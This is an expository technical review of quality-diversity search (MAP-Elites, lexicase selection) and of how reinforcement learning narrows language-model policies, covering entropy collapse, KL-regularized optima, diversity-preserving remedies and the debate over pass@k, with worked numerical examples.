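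The result also depended heavily on the choice of descriptor. MAP-Elites grouped collections by the number of elements they covered, so it could progress in steps from an empty collection to a complete one. The proof follows the steps of the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the set that covers the most new elements relative to its weight and has the same guarantee. Qian and colleagues proved that local competition can avoid a trap, but a user who knows which descriptor will provide the right steps may not need a quality-diversity algorithm.

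### Splitting the objective into parts

Comparisons with ordinary selection may also favour quality-diversity algorithms because these algorithms receive a description of each candidate as well as its score, while ordinary selection receives only the score. Boldi and Spector (2023) make this point in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* and argue that a fair comparison would use an algorithm that receives the parts of the score separately.

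Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) ran a comparison of this kind in *Objectives Are All You Need*. One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete tour. The team divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the squares visited in each as a separate objective.

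They chose parents by lexicase selection. This method puts the objectives in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first one. If several tie, it keeps those that do best on the second, and continues until one is left. It reshuffles the objectives before choosing the next parent. Suppose three tours have these counts in the four quarters of the board:

| Tour | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total | Chance of being chosen |
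|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 14 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 50% |
| Y | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 25% |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 17 | 25% |

Selection by total score would always choose Y. Lexicase selection chooses X whenever the first or second quarter comes first in the order, and Z whenever the fourth does. Z has by far the lowest total but survives because it is the best on the fourth quarter.

With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. In a deceptive maze, Boldi and colleagues divided the reward for approaching the goal according to where the robot earned it. Every method reached the goal except lexicase selection with a single objective, though MAP-Elites was slower. Lexicase selection also had higher QD-scores in both tasks, although it never used the descriptor on which that score is based.

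These experiments show that an algorithm can keep useful variety without measuring it. They don't show that variety was unnecessary, since the undivided objective failed in the maze and the divided one preserved specialists. Dividing the reward by time, for example into quarters of the run, worked about as well as dividing the maze by location. This suggests that dividing by location didn't work merely because it built in the descriptor that MAP-Elites used, the robot's final position. The evidence is limited to two deceptive tasks with ten runs per method. In a maze with a score that wasn't deceptive, dividing by time explored poorly.

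More variety doesn't always help. In *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, Jundt and Helmuth (2019) evolved short programs and added novelty as a further objective. On a problem about counting syllables, this raised a measure of behavioural diversity from just under 0.80 to over 0.90, but fewer runs found a solution. Lexicase selection without novelty kept enough variety, and it consistently beat both tournament selection and pure novelty search.

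### Archives of programs written by language models

Since 2025, engineers have used similar archives to search for computer programs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to existing programs and an automatic test scores the results. Its program database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange members. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, also uses both.

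Islands protect variety less reliably than grid cells do. Selection for the same objective tends to make islands alike unless different discoveries happen to arise on them, and exchanging members spreads the best program to all of them. A grid keeps a cell for an unusual program no matter how well programs in other cells perform.

It is unclear how much of AlphaEvolve's success comes from its archive. DeepMind tested a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time, and it did worse than the full system. But that version couldn't build on earlier improvements, so the result shows the value of accumulating improvements more than the value of variety. A test of variety would compare the archive with a single population that keeps only the highest-scoring programs, using the same language model and number of attempts for both.

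### The cost of keeping many kinds

MAP-Elites spends most of its effort on solutions that aren't the best. With 13,000 occupied cells, the fastest gait is the parent of only one in 13,000 new gaits, on average. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) notes that selection pressure falls as the collection grows. In the soft-robot experiment, MAP-Elites did worse than ordinary selection on precision, which compares each solution with the best that any run found for its cell. Ordinary selection had concentrated on far fewer cells and improved those more.

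The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features. Six features with five values each make 15,625 cells, so the 40 million trials for the walking robot came to about 2,560 per cell. Ten features would make almost 9.8 million cells and leave about four trials for each. A coarser grid needs fewer trials but puts unlike solutions in the same cell, which keeps only one of them. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that this can remove a stepping stone that scores slightly worse than its neighbour but has more potential.

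Some of the work done on weak cells becomes useful when the algorithm can combine solutions. Hutchinson and colleagues extended MAP-Elites to copy whole stretches of genetic code from two parents, as well as making its usual small changes. On a simulated two-legged walker, average coverage rose from 78.8% to 80.9% over 20 runs, and the QD-score rose by about 11%. A grid suits this kind of mixing because it supplies parents that behave differently.

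As in novelty search, the user also has to decide which differences count. For the walking robot, this choice mattered surprisingly little. Cully and colleagues got similar results when they picked six features at random from a list of 63, though people who understood walking robots had written the list. The features that matter in pictures or stories are much harder to write down.

In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn the features from people instead. They show someone three solutions and ask which of the last two is more like the first. They train a model on these answers to place similar solutions close together, and MAP-Elites uses the resulting dimensions as the axes of its grid. On standard robot tasks, this worked about as well as features chosen by experts, and it made the output of an image generator more varied. The method still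 protects only differences that the people judging notice.

Mouret and Clune acknowledge that standard MAP-Elites can't add a new kind of niche during a run, because the user defines every possible niche before the search begins. Bacteria can create new niches as they evolve, because one strain's waste can feed another.

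## How reinforcement learning narrows a policy

MAP-Elites keeps a mediocre robot if it is the best in its own cell. Standard reinforcement learning for a language model has no cells, and all possible answers to a question share one probability distribution, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. How much the model narrows depends on how each training step changes these probabilities and on which policies ultimately score best.

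### One policy-gradient update

At each position in an answer, a language model uses a softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens of well-rewarded answers more likely. One round of GRPO works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
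3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.
4. The algorithm changes the parameters slightly, raising the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowering it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage.

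In each cycle, the model writes new answers, and the algorithm learns only from those. If a correct solution has a probability of 1%, it is missing from a batch of eight answers about 92% of the time.

Many versions also limit how much one round can change a token's probability. They commonly stop raising it once it has grown by 20%, so a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one round, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012.

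### Entropy collapse and the accuracy curve

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how a policy's entropy changes over thousands of these updates. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems, using no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came within the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

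Accuracy $R$ on test problems followed the policy's entropy $H$ closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Cui and colleagues averaged the entropy over all token positions, so $e^H$ is roughly the effective number of tokens that the model chooses between at a typical position. The formula is a straight line in that number. Accuracy rises by $a$ for each effective choice that disappears, and it tops out at $b - a$, when only one choice is left.

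The curve was regular enough to predict the rest of a run. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. When they trained one of these models with three algorithms, all three runs followed the same curve.

They conclude that the model trades entropy for reward. But the fit would look much the same if rising accuracy caused part of the fall in entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of whole answers into parts. If $\rho$ is the share of correct answers, $H^+$ the entropy among correct answers and $H^-$ the entropy among wrong ones, then

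$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^+ + (1-\rho)H^-,$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong and never exceeds 0.69. In their experiments, $H^-$ was usually several times as large as $H^+$, since there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose $H^+$ is 10 and $H^-$ is 40. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from 34.5 to 22.7, although the correct answers are as varied as before.

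The curve doesn't hold in every setting either. Cui and colleagues point out that entropy behaved differently for other teams, who used different models or training data that the current policy didn't generate. Jin and colleagues found both positive and negative correlations between entropy and accuracy.

The theory of why entropy falls is on firmer ground. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each answer, one small step of plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes entropy by about

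$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(\ln p,\; pA),$$

where $p$ is an answer's probability and $A$ its advantage. For natural gradient ascent the second term is just $A$, which gives the same covariance rule as for selection in a herd. Reinforcing an answer that is already likely lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. Take a policy with two answers at 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.33. If training moves the common answer up to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If it moves the rare answer up to 0.2, entropy rises to 0.50. Penalizing a rare wrong answer also lowers entropy, because it takes probability from an answer that had little.

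In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance and the drop in entropy at each step, and the two curves had similar shapes. The covariance was largest early on and stayed positive throughout. It was also higher for questions that were easy for the model. The answers a pretrained model gives most often tend to be the correct ones, so most reinforcement goes to answers that are already common.

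### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning could narrow a policy because the best policy under the objective is narrow, or because training produces a narrow policy when broader ones would score just as well. We can separate these cases by working out the optimum without considering how training reaches it.

With KL regularization, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

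where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This is the same problem as one step of mirror descent, with the reference policy in place of the previous one and $1/\beta$ as the step size. The only optimum is therefore an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

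where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.343 | 0.084 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.625 | 0.375 | about $10^{-435}$ |

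If the reward is finite and $\beta$ is above zero, the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy could give. In the last row, this probability is too small to matter in practice.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses the formula to argue that common settings make the optimal policy narrow. Under that policy, the odds between two answers are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap multiplies them by 2.7.

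When rewards are equal, the factor is 1 for every $\beta$, so the ratio of A to B stays at 5 to 3 in every row of the table. If the reference policy had favoured A by a thousand to one, the optimal policy would too, and weakening the penalty would not change that ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues count both cases as collapse because they call a policy diverse only if all its high-reward answers are likely. But the cases differ in whether optimization *destroys* diversity. A small reward gap can eliminate an answer that the reference policy often gave, whereas with equal rewards the optimal policy keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy.

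Without any penalty, as in Cui and colleagues' runs, the optimum is no longer unique. If A and B are both correct and every correct answer gets a reward of 1, a policy that always gives A scores as well as one that splits evenly between A and B. Which one training reaches depends on the path it takes.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the path always ends in collapse, whatever the exploration strategy, the entropy regularization or the optimization algorithm. Common answers turn up more often in the samples, so they receive more reinforcement and become more common still. For a softmax policy with one score per answer, trained by plain gradient ascent, they prove that

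$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the average reward.

In the example with A, B and C, the average reward starts at 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so A gains on B even though they are equally good. For rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the right-hand side always equals $(p_A - p_B)\,p_C$, so A's gain slows as the wrong answer, C, disappears. Natural gradient ascent, which follows the replicator equation, keeps the ratio of A to B fixed.

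The table solves both versions exactly. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Share of C (wrong) | Plain gradient: A | Plain gradient: B | Ratio of A to B | Time | Natural gradient: A | Natural gradient: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 10% | 0.593 | 0.307 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.563 | 0.338 |
| 1% | 0.782 | 0.208 | 3.8 | 63 | 0.619 | 0.371 |
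| 0.1% | 0.904 | 0.095 | 9.5 | 570 | 0.624 | 0.375 |
| 0.01% | 0.965 | 0.035 | 28 | 5,300 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Under the plain gradient, the ratio of A's probability to B's has no upper limit. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two scores, the difference $e^{-\theta_B} - e^{-\theta_A}$ stays constant throughout training. As A's score keeps rising, B's levels off, and B's probability approaches zero. Sinha and colleagues are right that plain gradient ascent would eventually eliminate B, but this takes a very long time. They describe the ratio as growing exponentially, whereas here it eventually grows roughly with the square root of time. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, B still makes up a fifth of its answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up without changing the path the scores follow, because it multiplies all the advantages for a question by the same number.

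The rest of the claim doesn't hold. Natural gradient ascent maximizes the same expected reward and keeps B at 37.5% indefinitely. A KL penalty also prevents the collapse, because the optimum keeps A and B at a ratio of 5 to 3. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds under KL regularization as long as the objective is still expected return, but adding a penalty changes the objective. An exact tie between A and B would also survive under the plain gradient, but the slightest disturbance would break it. Without a penalty, B disappears under both the plain and natural gradients if A's reward is even slightly higher than B's.

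### Losses from sampling noise

These calculations use exact gradients, but a real algorithm estimates the gradient from a handful of samples. Huang and colleagues show that the resulting noise lowers entropy by itself. They analyse the case where every answer earns a reward of 1 and the algorithm doesn't subtract the average reward. The expected change in each answer's probability is close to zero, yet entropy falls on average. If two answers start at 50% each, noise may move them to 60% and 40% or the other way round. The average probability of each is still 50%, but entropy is 0.67 in both cases, down from 0.69. Genetic drift reduces diversity in a population in the same way. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of each step, which may not be true for a large network.

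The noise can keep narrowing a policy after the policy has stopped making mistakes. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a very small transformer learned to find routes through a network of 100 points. With policy-gradient training and no KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. Even after that, the number of different correct routes in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one route for each pair of points. Its accuracy on new pairs also dropped.

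This version of policy gradient gave each correct route a reward of 1 without subtracting the average, so it kept updating even when every route was correct. In GRPO, all the advantages are zero once every answer in a group is correct, so the updates stop. This explanation fits Huang and colleagues' experiments, in which algorithms that compared each reward with a baseline lost less entropy and ended with a similar reward.

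The best evidence on language models comes from problems where a program can tell one correct solution from another. D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark with five kinds of problem, including graph colouring, algebra and short Python programs. They measured the chance that two correct answers to a problem represent different solutions, so wrong answers don't count towards diversity. For Qwen2.5-3B, this chance fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms and all five kinds of problem. The model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

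They also tested seven leading commercial and open models, which averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem on tasks with up to 355. They had no copies of these models from before reinforcement learning to compare, so they couldn't tell how much of the narrowing reinforcement learning caused.

### Remedies that move the optimum

An entropy bonus adds a reward for spreading probability widely. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so the optimal policy gives equally rewarded answers equal probability. Wrong answers also get some probability, which adds up when there are many of them. If one correct answer earns a reward of 1, 1,000 wrong answers earn 0, and the bonus has weight $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy is wrong 4% of the time. With a million wrong answers, it is wrong 98% of the time.

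An entropy bonus may also reward the wrong kind of variety. Sinha and colleagues used a grid with two equally good destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. Even with an entropy bonus, GRPO ended up at the first destination almost every time. A policy that chose evenly among all 42 routes would already have gone there 83% of the time. Cui and colleagues found simple entropy bonuses ineffective, though Jin and colleagues had more success with one that applied only when entropy fell below its starting level.

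A stronger KL penalty preserves variety but can prevent the model from improving. In the route-finding experiment by Wang and colleagues, stronger penalties kept more distinct routes but lowered training accuracy. Huang and colleagues saw the same conflict when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths, where a strong penalty severely limited the reward. On D'Aliberti and colleagues' benchmark, the penalty strengths that kept more kinds of solution gave a lower pass@8.

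An ordinary KL penalty penalizes the model for moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, which is the purpose of the training. Huang and colleagues propose conditional KL, which penalizes only changes in the balance among correct answers. For each correct answer, it takes the log of the ratio of current to starting probability and compares it with the average for all correct answers in the group. Suppose correct answers A and B start at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If they rise to 0.625 and 0.375, both have gained 25% and there is no penalty. If A rises to 0.7 while B stays at 0.3, the method lowers A's reward and raises B's. In their runs, conditional KL preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty, with consistently higher accuracy.

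Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the direction of the KL divergence matters. The usual penalty averages over the trained policy's answers, so dropping an answer that the reference policy gives adds little to the penalty. It adds a lot under the forward version, which averages over the reference policy's answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the usual direction for much of the collapse. They report that models trained with it, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. They also report that using the forward version or a symmetric one improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO.

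GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the penalty's strength matters more than its direction. The optimum under the forward penalty is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - R(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This also leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged, but when rewards are unequal, the results can differ greatly between the two directions. If two answers start at 50% each, with a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, the odds in favor of the better answer become about 200 to 1 under the forward penalty and $10^{43}$ to 1 under the reverse penalty. With the forward penalty, the weaker answer would still appear occasionally in a large sample, though both policies are narrow.

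The gains that Li and colleagues report may not come from the penalty's direction alone. They also applied the penalty only to problems that the starting model already solved reliably, and computed it from that model's stored answers. The model therefore kept training on its old solutions to those problems, while it trained on all the others without a penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues prefer to change the rewards. Their method picks the good answer $z$ that the reference policy gives most often and replaces the reward of every other good answer $y$ with

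$$R(z) + \beta\left(\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right).$$

In the formula for the optimum, the bonus cancels the reference policy's preference, so all good answers become equally likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, B's reward would be 1.051 and A's would still be 1. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the bonus improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. But it equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so a solution that can be written in many ways still has a higher total probability than one with a single wording.

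### Rewards that fall as an answer becomes common

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the group of samples. If A and B both have a reward of 1, and six of eight samples give A while two give B, each A earns $1/0.75 = 1.33$ and each B earns $1/0.25 = 4$. This frequency-dependent selection protects rare answers and closely resembles fitness sharing in genetic algorithms. In theory, each outcome settles at a share proportional to its original reward, so A and B would each reach 50%.

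The method was tested on Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, using problems with a known list of valid answers. The test measured how much of the list the trained model could produce.

| Training method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

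FlowRL also tries to match probability to reward, but it did no better than GRPO on two of the three tasks. The method also helped in drug design, where it found 7,371 high-scoring molecules on one task in a fixed number of attempts, compared with 5,695 for an established algorithm. On a harder task, it found 1,478, while the established algorithm found about one.

The method needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, and enough samples to estimate how common each answer is. With groups of four samples, the result on the causal graphs fell to 17.6%, hardly better than ordinary GRPO. Larger groups didn't reliably help, because a very rare answer can receive a very large reward and destabilize training.

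Matching probability to reward also gives some probability to mediocre answers. If one answer earns 0.9 and another 0.3, the policy settles at 75% and 25%, although always giving the first would score higher. An online essay, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposed a related change that stops reinforcing an action once the algorithm has learned to predict its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the resulting policy would choose the worse option 27% of the time. A commenter objected that if the options are saving a life and committing murder, we want the policy to always choose the first. In the essay's one experiment, a simple game, the policy kept its variety but drifted slowly towards what looked like random play.

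### Changes to the updates and the training data

Cui and colleagues base two remedies on their covariance result. Most of the loss of entropy comes from a small share of tokens that combine a high probability with a high advantage. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of tokens with positive covariance out of the update. KL-Cov instead penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the largest covariance. Cui and colleagues could hold entropy at different levels by adjusting how many tokens they restricted, and they report better results on maths problems. But neither method distinguishes between variety in correct answers and variety in wrong ones.

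Distribution matching works on the whole group of sampled answers. In *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues compute a target share for each answer from its reward, and penalize the difference between this target and the model's relative preference for the answer. On hard optimization problems such as finding short routes, their model's solutions averaged 43.9% on a measure of quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. With problems given as images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%, and maths results improved by 2.0%. These gains are in quality, so they are more direct evidence that exploration helps than that variety survived. The penalty can't protect a solution missing from the current group.

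Replay protects solutions that the model might otherwise lose. Each time the model finds a new kind of correct solution to a training problem, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example. They then regularly train the model on all the stored solutions to that problem with equal weight, so a solution it found once counts as much as one it found a thousand times. The store resembles a MAP-Elites grid with one cell for each kind of correct solution.

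On the easiest level of d'Aliberti and colleagues' benchmark, with Qwen2.5-0.5B, combining replay with MaxRL, a recent algorithm, raised pass@8 by 90% over a standard variant of GRPO and produced 1.9 times as many effective solutions. Several rival methods did well on one kind of problem but not on the others. When the researchers trained the model on stored solutions in proportion to how often it had found them, rather than equally, average accuracy was about the same but variety was lower. This suggests that the accuracy came from replaying old successes at all, and the extra variety from replaying them equally.

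On the Python problems and a meal-planning task, however, a KL penalty preserved more diversity than replay because the starting model's outputs were already so varied. Replay can keep only solutions the model has already found, and it needs a program to recognize new ones. Such programs exist for graph colouring, but nobody has a reliable one for deciding whether two short stories have different plots.

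## What a narrower language model can no longer do

A model can give fewer different answers without losing any ability. If it used to find ten correct proofs of a theorem and now gives only one of them, it can still prove the theorem. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, doesn't measure this kind of narrowing. It falls only when the total probability of a correct answer drops on some problem.

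Pass@1 can rise at the same time, as in this invented test with two problems:

| Model | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Training nearly triples pass@1 but cuts the chance of solving the second problem on each attempt from 2% to 0.1%. The starting model has an even chance of solving that problem within about 34 attempts, while the trained model needs about 690. The trained model is much better for someone who takes the first answer, but the starting model may be better for someone who can keep sampling until an answer passes a program's check.

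### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, and compared trained models with their starting models on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

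The starting models could already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and reduces the range of problems that a model can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend that range.

One objection is that maths benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model with hundreds of attempts can guess it. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. If so, pass@k overstates what the starting model can do. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by reading the answers to the hardest problems each model solved on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The starting model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model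 for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

### Rare answers in small groups

A model can lose a correct answer because training never samples it. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples. If training uses 20 such groups for the problem, the answer has a 20% chance of never appearing, even if its probability stays at 1%. Yet 256 samples from the starting model would include it 92% of the time.

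When all eight answers sampled for a problem are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the problem doesn't push the model toward or away from any of them. But updates for other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare correct answer even rarer. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that pass@k falls this way. With exact gradients and a KL penalty, the best policy would make any correct answer more likely, so in this account the loss comes from small samples rather than the objective.

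Zhou tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B with competition maths problems. The remedy applies GRPO to a problem only if the starting model solves that problem at least once in eight attempts. For all other problems, it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting policy.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
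| GRPO | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protected problems | 29.0% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Ordinary GRPO ends only 0.8 points below the starting model, about as much as its results varied between runs. The 4.7-point gap between the two training methods is better evidence, since it appeared in all three pairs of runs. In a single run that left out the protected problems, pass@256 was 70.5%, so a little under half of the benefit may come from not training on them. On an easier benchmark, GRPO scored higher than the starting model at every $k$ tested.

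*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success is probably around 1/8, so its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is already almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256 but can still narrow the policy. In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

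They also tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model learned to solve some of these but no longer solved a larger number that the starting model could, so the total fell even though it had learned something new. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, by making the sampled wrong answers less likely, pass@256 rose above the starting level.

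Zhou protects unsolved problems from training, while Yuan and colleagues focus training on them. Both approaches did better than GRPO at 256 attempts, so it is still unclear which updates cause the damage. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning hard problems can extend the range of problems a model solves but makes it forget easier ones.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

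Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they may reach a token limit before they finish. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models of this kind, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. It splits each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the part due to changes in how often the model answers within the token limit, and reliability is the part due to changes in how often its finished answers are right. Reach counts the problems that the trained model solves but the starting model got wrong in eight finished attempts, minus the problems for which the reverse is true. Each problem is weighted by how often the successful model solves it.

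Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. If reach does not change, finishing more answers accounts for 18 points of the gain ($0.3 \times 0.6$) and higher reliability accounts for 6 points ($0.6 \times 0.1$).

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in the released models. The starting models closed most of this gap when Yang gave them more tokens. Where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers, the trained model gained mainly in reliability. Reach, meaning the ability to solve problems the starting model could not, added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved,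 and just five held up after further sampling and reading.

Losses of ability were also hard to find. On physics, the trained models solved 83% of the problems that their starting models solved, and the starting models solved 85% of those that the trained models solved. Chance explains some of the mismatch, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Given 24 more attempts, each model solved about a quarter of the problems that the other had failed eight times.

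But eight attempts can't rule out the losses that other teams found with 256. Yang also defines reach strictly. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the starting model never solved and didn't always finish, and Yang counts this as finishing or reliability rather than reach.

### Trained models that stayed ahead

Longer training may widen what a model can solve. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team used a small KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, so the penalty wouldn't hold the model near its starting point. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% in maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

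These figures don't show what happens with many attempts. *ProRL* (2025), a companion paper from NVIDIA, reports that the trained model stayed ahead at large $k$ too, and solved some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, and found that its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing more of its answers, though it also produced two of the five physics solutions that held up when checked. Yang didn't test logic puzzles, where NVIDIA's gain was largest.

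The clearest evidence that this loss is not inevitable comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications, which state exactly what a program should do, in the proof language Lean. They fine-tuned it on examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce the final model. On 300 test problems, the final model solved 88.2% within eight attempts, while the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% within 256. The final model was also far ahead at one and four attempts, so it led at every number of attempts up to 256. Within 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

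Their reward gave partial credit for answers that passed some of the checks. In 37% of the groups for this task, no answer passed every check, so the model would have learned nothing from a reward of 1 or 0. Partial credit distinguished better answers from worse ones in 88% of those groups. This may have avoided the problem that Zhou describes. However, the comparison is with the fine-tuned model, which could already have been narrower than the original because of fine-tuning.

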